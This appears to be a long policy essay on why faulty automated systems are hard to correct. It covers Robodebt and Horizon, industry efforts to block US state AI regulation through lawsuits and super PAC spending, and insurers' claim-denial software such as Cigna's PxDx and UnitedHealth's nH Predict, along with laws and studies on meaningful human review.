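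The Act did not cover people prosecuted by the government's benefits department (DWP), which had brought roughly 100 cases with the Post Office's support. In July 2026 the department had still not finished reviewing those cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Compensation has also been slow. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, blames the Post Office's adversarial approach more than its lawyers. The government reports progress on the inquiry's recommendations on a public online dashboard, which it last updated in October (Cabinet Office, *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry*, 2026).

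Parliament did not change the presumption about computers in the 2024 Act. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming it in January 2025, more than five years after Fraser's judgment. If prosecutors had to prove the reliability of every device, a routine case involving text messages could need an expert witness. The ministry therefore focused on evidence that software generates, such as a calculated shortfall, and proposed that the reform not cover messages and photographs that a device merely records.

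### Whether AI systems would be harder to correct

An AI system could last as long as Robodebt or Horizon without resisting anyone, if its managers had something to lose by admitting its faults and the people it harmed faced obstacles to challenging it. Some of these obstacles would be much the same as in those two cases, and others would probably be greater.

| Obstacle | Robodebt | Horizon | With an AI system |
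|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Officials misled the Ombudsman | The Post Office denied remote access | About as effective |
| Cost of challenge | The class action needed lawyers willing to risk going unpaid | Costs took most of the settlement | Could rise or fall |
| Burden of proof | Recipients had to find old payslips | Defendants had to show faults in software they could not inspect | Probably stronger |
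| Isolation of victims | Tribunal decisions stayed private | Subpostmasters heard that nobody else had problems | Probably stronger |
| Reliance on the system | The budget already included the savings | Every branch used Horizon | Stronger if the agency has dismissed the staff who could replace it |

A department can hide a legal opinion about a language model as easily as one about income averaging. AI might help investigators find hidden advice, since it can search millions of emails. But people witnessed the concealment at Social Services and the Post Office, and a lawyer who changes her advice under pressure can later testify about it. If a manager instead asks an AI model for legal advice 20 times and keeps only the favourable answer, nobody else has to know about the other 19. An inquiry could discover what the agency had been told only if the agency had preserved every version.

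Cheap legal help from AI could make appeals far more common. In the earlier example, if 5,000 of the 10,000 people appealed instead of 100, the agency would lose half the money and have to defend itself at thousands of hearings. False demands would then be much less profitable. But the agency could also use AI to fight the appeals, and a case about the model itself would still need expensive experts.

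A person accused by an AI model would probably face a heavier burden of proof than the people accused by Robodebt or Horizon. Anyone could check Robodebt's averaging by hand. Horizon's faults were harder to find, but they were at least departures from what accounting software should do. An AI model can give a false answer while working exactly as its developer intended, so a court that presumed it was "working properly" would still know very little about whether its answer was true. A defendant might prove that the model wrongly accuses 3% of honest people and still be unable to show that she was one of them. Experts could rerun her case with small changes, as auditors could with Albanian tenders, but only if the agency had kept the same version of the model. Courts could also require whoever relies on the model to disclose its error rate in similar cases.

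Victims might also find it harder to act together. Amato's case was so damaging because the government had used the same formula on everybody. A model that uses dozens of details about each person can be wrong for a different reason each time. The agency could cancel one debt, call it an unusual mistake and keep collecting the others. Statistics on thousands of decisions might reveal a pattern, but usually only the agency would have them.

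Reliance on a faulty system may be the most serious obstacle to stopping it. Australia could stop Robodebt in November 2019 without interrupting anyone's benefits, because the scheme only collected money. The Post Office could not turn off Horizon without closing its counters, and was still using it in 2025. An agency that let AI assess and pay claims would be in the Post Office's position. If it had also dismissed the officers who used to assess claims by hand, it would have nobody who knew how to pay people when a court ruled the system unlawful. The judge might then reasonably give the agency a year to fix the problem, and the system would keep making the same mistakes during that year.

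## The campaign to stop US states from regulating AI

Robodebt and Horizon lasted because officials and executives hid faults in systems already in use. A company with enough money could prevent correction earlier by stopping legislators from writing rules that would expose such faults. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth this way. The best test so far is in the United States, where AI investors and the Trump administration have tried since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. Congress has refused to ban state regulation of AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws, though California and New York first dropped some of the strongest provisions.

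### From a ten-year ban to an executive order

A federal law can override state laws, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The ban also covered "automated decision systems", a term broad enough to include older software, so it would probably have blocked laws like New York's on rent-setting programs. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected. Supporters in the Senate tied the ban to federal money for broadband, then offered to shorten it to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

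Supporters tried to attach a ban to the annual defence bill that autumn, and failed again. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot override state law by order, so the order works indirectly. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws. States that keep them could lose access to billions of dollars for broadband, S&P Global reported. The Senate had rejected a similar funding condition five months earlier.

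In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a narrower draft. It would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late September, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

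When Congress does nothing, state AI laws stay in force, but AI companies also avoid new federal rules. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and some members of the new Congress want strict regulation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Trump and 34 senators can block a federal AI law until his term ends in January 2029. Blocking a federal law is much easier than banning state AI laws, which takes a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

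### What the courts have done

The Justice Department's first target was a 2024 Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race or sex. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state, and the department joined the case in April 2026. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the department objected to an exemption for AI used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, arguing that it allowed unequal treatment without the justification the Constitution requires. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered a request to block it. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had repealed the law by July, but the administration was still citing it as a reason to act against state rules.

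The administration therefore got most of what it wanted in Colorado without winning a judgment. It is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed, because Colorado's legislators had postponed the law in 2025, before the executive order, after businesses complained that it was unworkable.

xAI did worse in Minnesota, which bans AI tools that make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech, and Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that the Justice Department supported the company. The judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. It has also appealed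 against a ruling in California, where a court refused to suspend a law that makes AI companies disclose what their training data contain.

No court has ruled a state AI law unconstitutional in these three cases. But the Minnesota judge based the decision partly on timing, so a company that sued earlier might do better.

### Who paid for the election campaigns

In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and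 his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated nonprofit in February 2026. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred its money from going towards elections. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First himself. Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while the other side spent heavily. It also had a commercial reason to accept rules on safety plans, because it already published one of its own.

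AI money was therefore not all on one side, which weakens the idea that AI wealth will automatically unite against regulation. By June, groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the elections and groups favouring lighter rules $22 million, according to figures that Fortune (2026) took from the publication Transformer. The spending in favour of safety rules is a fragile protection for the public, because much of it depends on one company continuing to think that regulation suits it. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 on its best-known race.

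### Where the money went and who won

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count by the writer Molly White that Stan cites. More than a quarter of it went to one New York primary, in which Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, sought the Democratic nomination for a safe seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

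Bores lost, which Leading the Future could claim as a victory, but the winner also wanted AI regulation. Piper (2026) reports in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Bores gained support after the attacks began. Nearly twice as much AI money was spent supporting him as opposing him, so his loss is poor evidence that money decides such races.

The record in the primaries looks much better for both networks. CNBC reported in July that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, one had lost and two had not yet faced a vote. Every candidate Public First supported had won except Bores. But a committee can raise its success rate by supporting people who would win anyway. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Most candidates with AI money behind them did badly in the closer races. The figures below come mainly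 from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
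| North Carolina, House district 1 | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama, House district 2 | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado, House district 8 | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

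All the losing candidates in the table are Republicans, in a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere. Their defeats show that AI money could not overcome a national swing, but it may still have had some effect. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Most advertisements would not have told voters what the donors wanted, and voters can hardly punish a campaign against AI regulation that they don't recognise. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that one arm of Leading the Future praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement, while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas advertisement never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading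 the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog group has complained that this breaks disclosure rules.

White argues in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the main purpose of the spending against Bores is to frighten other politicians. He would have had little influence on AI law as a junior member of Congress, but his defeat could warn others not to support AI regulation. If the $8.1 million spent against him persuaded ten legislators elsewhere to drop a bill each, it cost $810,000 per bill. Nobody has counted how many bills were dropped for this reason, and at least one legislator who came under pressure did not give in. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He criticised the AI super PACs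 in his campaign for the state senate and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

### The laws that passed anyway

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

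SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. An early draft of SB 53 required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators drop the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. A $1 million fine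 is less than a day's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. No other state requires this. California's legislators had dropped the same idea less than a year earlier, so a provision that lobbying helps to remove in one state can return in another, which a federal ban on state AI laws would have prevented.

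These laws help people find out that a model is dangerous, but that is only the first step in correcting the problem. SB 53 gives California regulators no power to stop a company from selling a model, even after an alarming incident report. New York came closest to creating such a power, but Hochul's changes removed it. Spending after the laws passed did not get them repealed, but earlier lobbying probably helped weaken them.

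### The case for one national rule

Companies have reasonable objections to state laws too. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the executive order is based on the premise that a "patchwork" of state rules holds back innovation more than one undemanding national standard, especially for start-ups. If 20 states regulated hiring software differently and complying cost $50,000 in each, a start-up with revenue of $5 million would spend a fifth of its revenue on compliance, while a company with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.02%. The rules could therefore protect large companies from new competitors.

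This argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which applied to many businesses that use AI, than against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Both exempt start-ups from their main duties. The two laws differ but don't conflict, because a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets New York's deadline and usually California's. State laws would conflict if one required something that another prohibited, such as adjusting a model's results to reduce differences between racial groups.

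Supporters of pre-emption also warn that state rules could let China overtake American companies. Requiring a published safety plan is unlikely to do that, because a plan costs very little compared with training a leading model, but a rule that delayed releases by a year might. The provision dropped from the RAISE Act is therefore both the most useful for correcting mistakes and the easiest to attack on these grounds.

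The objection that states lack expertise is harder to dismiss. Many state legislators work part-time with few staff, whereas federal agencies can use classified information about weapons to test models. Federal officials are therefore better placed to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. But this is an argument for federal rules, and the ten-year ban contained none. The Obernolte–Trahan draft is a better response to the industry's objections because it would set federal rules in place of the state rules it blocks.

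### What happened with tobacco

Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as a precedent for companies turning wealth into political protection. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets and barred states from requiring a different one. In 1969 it also barred states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds. The companies had accepted a weak federal rule that protected them from stronger state rules.

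The protection lasted for decades, but states could still sue to recover the cost of treating smokers. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to limit their advertising. In 2009 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes. Smoking among American adults has fallen from about 42% in 1965 to just over 10%, though millions of smokers died in the meantime.

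Tobacco companies delayed correction but did not prevent it. AI companies might eventually have more leverage than they did. Governments collected tobacco taxes but never needed cigarettes to pay benefits or run an army, whereas a government could depend on an AI company for those services and for much of its tax revenue.

### How to recognise lasting protection

AI donors have gained some access to the winners they backed, and may have made legislators who fear being targeted as Bores was more cautious. They have not secured a ban on state laws, and the 99–1 vote suggests that they were a long way from getting one. The most valuable help they have received is the executive order and the Justice Department's lawsuits, which needed no vote in Congress and which a new president could withdraw in 2029.

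A federal ban would be harder to reverse, because Congress would have to pass another law to undo it. A three-year ban with enforceable federal duties would look like an ordinary political bargain, but one with no end date and no duties would be much closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, particularly if it also stopped people harmed by AI from suing. A Supreme Court ruling that the Constitution protects AI output as speech would be even harder to reverse, because neither Congress nor a state could repeal it. xAI's case against Minnesota could lead to such a ruling.

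To test whether the spending deters legislators, researchers could compare those who had similar views on AI before August 2025 but faced different risks of an expensive primary, and see which of them withdrew bills or stopped proposing them. If those at higher risk did so even where voters wanted regulation, that would suggest the spending works even without winning elections. The Illinois audits will provide another test from 2028. The spending will have failed to prevent correction if the audits find serious faults and the state makes companies fix them, but it will have succeeded if legislators abolish the audits after the first bad report.

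## Insurers' claim-denial software and laws that require a human decision

Many legislators want a person to make the final decision, in addition to audits of AI. American health insurers were already required to have doctors review medical denials when they adopted the two systems described here. At Cigna, doctors signed over 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company records that ProPublica obtained. At UnitedHealth, doctors also sign the denials, but patients allege that the decisions really come from an algorithm called nH Predict. California and the European Union have written more detailed rules about what the person must do, but experiments suggest that people often miss a program's errors even when they have time to look.

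### How Cigna denied claims in batches

Cigna's process, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), handled claims for tests and treatments that patients had already received. Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses for which it would pay for each procedure. A program compared each claim with the list and put mismatches in a batch for denial. One of the company's doctors, known as medical directors, then signed the batch electronically. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Each patient got a letter saying the procedure was not medically necessary.

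Denying 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. One Cigna medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

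Before PxDx, Cigna had paid many small claims without question, because a review by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff expected 17,800 more denials a year and savings of $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a proper review cost even $200, reviewing all of them would have cost $3.6 million, so the denials were worth making only if nobody spent much time on them. As with Robodebt, the cost of human judgement had protected people. PxDx removed that protection, although doctors still signed the denials.

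Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It says PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests, uses neither AI nor an algorithm, and denies nobody care because the patient has already had the procedure. Cigna also disputes that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers in its spreadsheets. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. He may be right about many of the claims, but a list of codes cannot show whether a particular patient had an unusual reason for a test.

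Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plan promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that a director who controls PxDx satisfies this. The judge rejected that reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). He was ruling on Cigna's motion to dismiss the case (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*), so he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true and has not decided whether they are. He also ruled that three of the patients could not sue over PxDx because Cigna had given evidence that it denied their claims in another way, which suggests that patients struggle to find out even which process rejected their claims.

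In August 2026 the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### How UnitedHealth uses nH Predict

The second case is Medicare Advantage, in which the federal government pays private insurers a fixed amount per member to provide Medicare, its health insurance for older Americans. An insurer therefore keeps more money if a patient recovering from a stroke or broken hip leaves a nursing facility sooner.

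UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the company's review procedure. nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient will stay by comparing her with similar past patients. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to plan her discharge and to help choose the dates for reviewing her case. On each date the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators may not deny care. About 1,500 of them review continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors in all. UnitedHealth says the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

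The patients allege that nH Predict replaced the doctors. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, lost his coverage after about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Potter, a critic of the industry, also cites a report by the news site STAT on internal documents that set a 2023 target for staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a 20-day projection, 1% is less than five hours. If the report is accurate, staff had very little freedom to act on what they saw at the bedside.

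Even on UnitedHealth's account, the estimate can influence who loses coverage. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, but the tool projects 17 days for one and 30 for the other. If coordinators schedule reviews accordingly, the first patient faces a possible denial about two weeks earlier, even though no doctor has looked at the projection. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient for whom the tool projected 16.6 days and whose lawyer said the denial came on day 17. One match could be a coincidence, but records of thousands of stays would show whether denials cluster around the projected date.

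The subcommittee's staff found that UnitedHealth denied 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. These figures don't show that nH Predict caused the rise. They cover admissions, whereas the lawsuit is mostly about cutting stays short, and UnitedHealth told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not decide admissions. The company was also testing other software, including a model that made reviews faster and denials more common. According to the minutes of a company meeting, denials increased because of evidence that reviewers had previously missed.

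The same investigation found that CVS, another large insurer, tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and concluded that it threatened profits by approving too many cases. In 2022 CVS gave low priority to a plan to require advance approval less often, because the lost savings were too large. An insurer that uses software to find savings will probably issue more denials even when the software works as intended.

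A judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining question is whether the company broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what it was for, and how the company rewarded coordinators, but not the source code or data (*Order*, 2026). The court expressly left open whether the tool decides coverage. The patients also want compensation for overpaying for their insurance, and by August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence to that claim, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026),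 the patients have until 31 December to ask to represent everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The suit, filed after Lokken's death, will by then be more than four years old.

### What appeals reveal

Potter explains that the 90% error rate often quoted for nH Predict comes from the patients' complaint and refers only to appealed denials. Better figures now exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole, though not for nH Predict. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, summarises federal inspectors' findings on nursing facilities. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* gives figures for all services, as does its *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*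 (2026), which analyses the largest insurers.

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna's PxDx | 5% | Not public | Cigna's own forecast |
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | 0.2% | 90% | Alleged in the lawsuit |
| Admission to skilled nursing facilities, Medicare Advantage | 18% | 95% | Federal inspectors' finding |
| All services, Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | Insurers' reports to the government |
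| All services, largest Medicare Advantage insurers, 2025 | Not published | 67% | Insurers' published figures |

Out of 1,000 denied nursing admissions, patients or their doctors appeal 180 and win 171. Nobody knows how many of the other 820 denials were wrong. If 95% were, as with the appealed ones, that would be 779, but people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. KFF points out that an insurer may give in to avoid the next stage, where an independent reviewer hears the case and a loss hurts the plan's quality rating. Some reversals may also reflect missing paperwork that arrived later. Whatever the reason, a first review is not working well if 95% of its appealed denials are overturned. The denial also delays care after a hospital stay by five or six days on average, even for people who win.

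The Senate staff found that in December 2022 a UnitedHealth working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. The company could use such predictions to correct bad denials before sending them, or to approve care only for people likely to appeal. The staff did not establish that UnitedHealth did either.

### What the law counts as a human decision

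California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers AI, algorithms and other software that insurers use to judge medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients. Cigna's objection that PxDx isn't AI would not exempt it from this law, and a doctor who denied a claim without opening the file would break the law. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, and federal law keeps it from applying to Medicare Advantage or to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires the medical director to use independent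 judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. European regulators say in their guidance that token human involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The right has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to, with tighter limits on health data. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In those cases, a human has to review the decision only if the person asks, which few people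 might do.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a human signature. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. On this reasoning, how often reviewers depart from the software is evidence of whether they are making the decision. A European insurer whose doctors nearly always followed an estimate like nH Predict's therefore could not defend itself by pointing to their signatures.

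Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. It does not require a person to make each decision. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

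These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list includes public benefits and the pricing of health insurance, but not private insurers' handling of claims. A simple matching list like PxDx might also fall outside the Act's definition of AI. The EU's rules for platform workers go further on some automated decisions about work.

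### Do reviewers catch errors?

In a 2022 review, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly could not provide the oversight that the policies required, and that the rules made flawed systems look acceptable while shifting blame to front-line staff. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. Few offices used language models when he wrote, but later experiments mostly support his conclusions.

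In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from a language model. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnosis, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct advice. The doctors were free to ignore the model, but some evidently didn't notice its errors. A real system would probably be wrong in fewer than half of cases, which could make each error harder to spot.

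Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction for each error they flagged let more wrong suggestions through. RealPage had likewise made it easier to accept a suggested rent than to reject it. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Also in 2025, the European Commission's research centre found that professionals overseeing hiring and lending decisions followed discriminatory AI advice about as often as fair advice.

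Giving people time and paying them for correct answers helps them catch an AI's mistakes, but perhaps not enough. Shaw and Nave (2026) let people consult an AI model on reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether it was right. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without AI when the model was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy in a later experiment where people received feedback and were paid for correct answers.

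None of these studies tested insurers' medical directors, who know more about claims than volunteers do about puzzles but may have only seconds to review each claim. There is also evidence against requiring human review everywhere. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. If software comes to judge medical necessity more accurately than doctors, a doctor who overrules it could make more mistakes than she corrects. Another reason to keep her is that she can refuse to approve denials when an insurer changes the software to deny more valid claims, provided she can still tell that this is happening.

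### Why reviewers defer

Quotas are the clearest reason doctors didn't open the files. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A doctor who opened every file would have fallen thousands of cases behind her colleagues, and the scorecard would not have shown why she was slower.

Blame also gives reviewers a reason to follow the software. A reviewer who follows it when it is wrong can say that she followed the procedure, but if she overrides it and is wrong, the mistake is hers. Suppose she thinks a denial is 60% likely to be mistaken. The patient would want her to reverse it, but if her manager questions only overrides, signing the denial is safer for her.

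Some reviewers also lack the information to disagree. Former Cigna doctors said that claims in the PxDx queue lacked details as basic as the patient's sex. A reviewer who sees only the two mismatched codes that the program compared will reach the same result.

Errors are also harder to notice when they are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people doing a search task resembling baggage screening missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. If the software made fewer errors, reviewers could therefore miss a larger share of those that remained.

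People who rely on automated systems may also lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign clinics at random, so a heavier workload or a change in patients might explain part of the fall. If reliance on AI caused the fall, it did so within months and among experienced doctors.

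### A thousand denials a day

Suppose software proposes 1,000 denials a day, and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each denial can read the codes but not the patient's record, so assume she catches 5% of the wrong denials. A reviewer who spends ten minutes can read the record and the treating doctor's reasons, so assume she catches 80%. Assume also that reviewers cost $150 an hour and 5% of wrongly denied patients appeal and win.

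| | Five seconds each | Ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Total review time | 1 hour 23 minutes | 167 hours |
| Reviewers needed, at eight hours a day | 1, for part of the day | 21 |
| Daily cost of review | $208 | $25,000 |
| Wrong denials caught by reviewers | 5 | 80 |
| Corrected later on appeal | About 5 | 1 |
| Wrong denials that stand | About 90 | 19 |

Ten minutes is a reasonable time to spend reviewing a request. UnitedHealth's managers heard in 2021 that one new tool had cut review time by six to ten minutes, so the original reviews must have taken longer than that.

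If each claim is for a $350 test, careful review costs the insurer about $25,000 a day for staff and another $25,000 for the 71 extra claims it has to pay. If each is for a nursing stay, which costs Medicare $16,000 on average, the extra claims come to over $1.1 million. Patients gain far more from careful review when claims are expensive, but the insurer also loses far more, so competition alone is unlikely to make insurers review claims carefully.

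The insurer could save most of the labour and still correct most of the errors if it chose to use predictions from a model like the one UnitedHealth discussed to select denials for review. Suppose the model picks out 200 denials that include 80 of the wrong ones. Five reviewers could spend ten minutes on each denial and catch 64 of those errors.

### Making review effective

A legal minimum review time would stop the worst abuses, but a reviewer can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. She also needs the patient's full record, the software's reason for the denial and a way to call the treating doctor. Her employer must let her reverse a denial with no more paperwork than it takes to confirm one, and must not set targets tied to the software's projections. It could evaluate her by how many of her denials are overturned on appeal instead of how many she signs.

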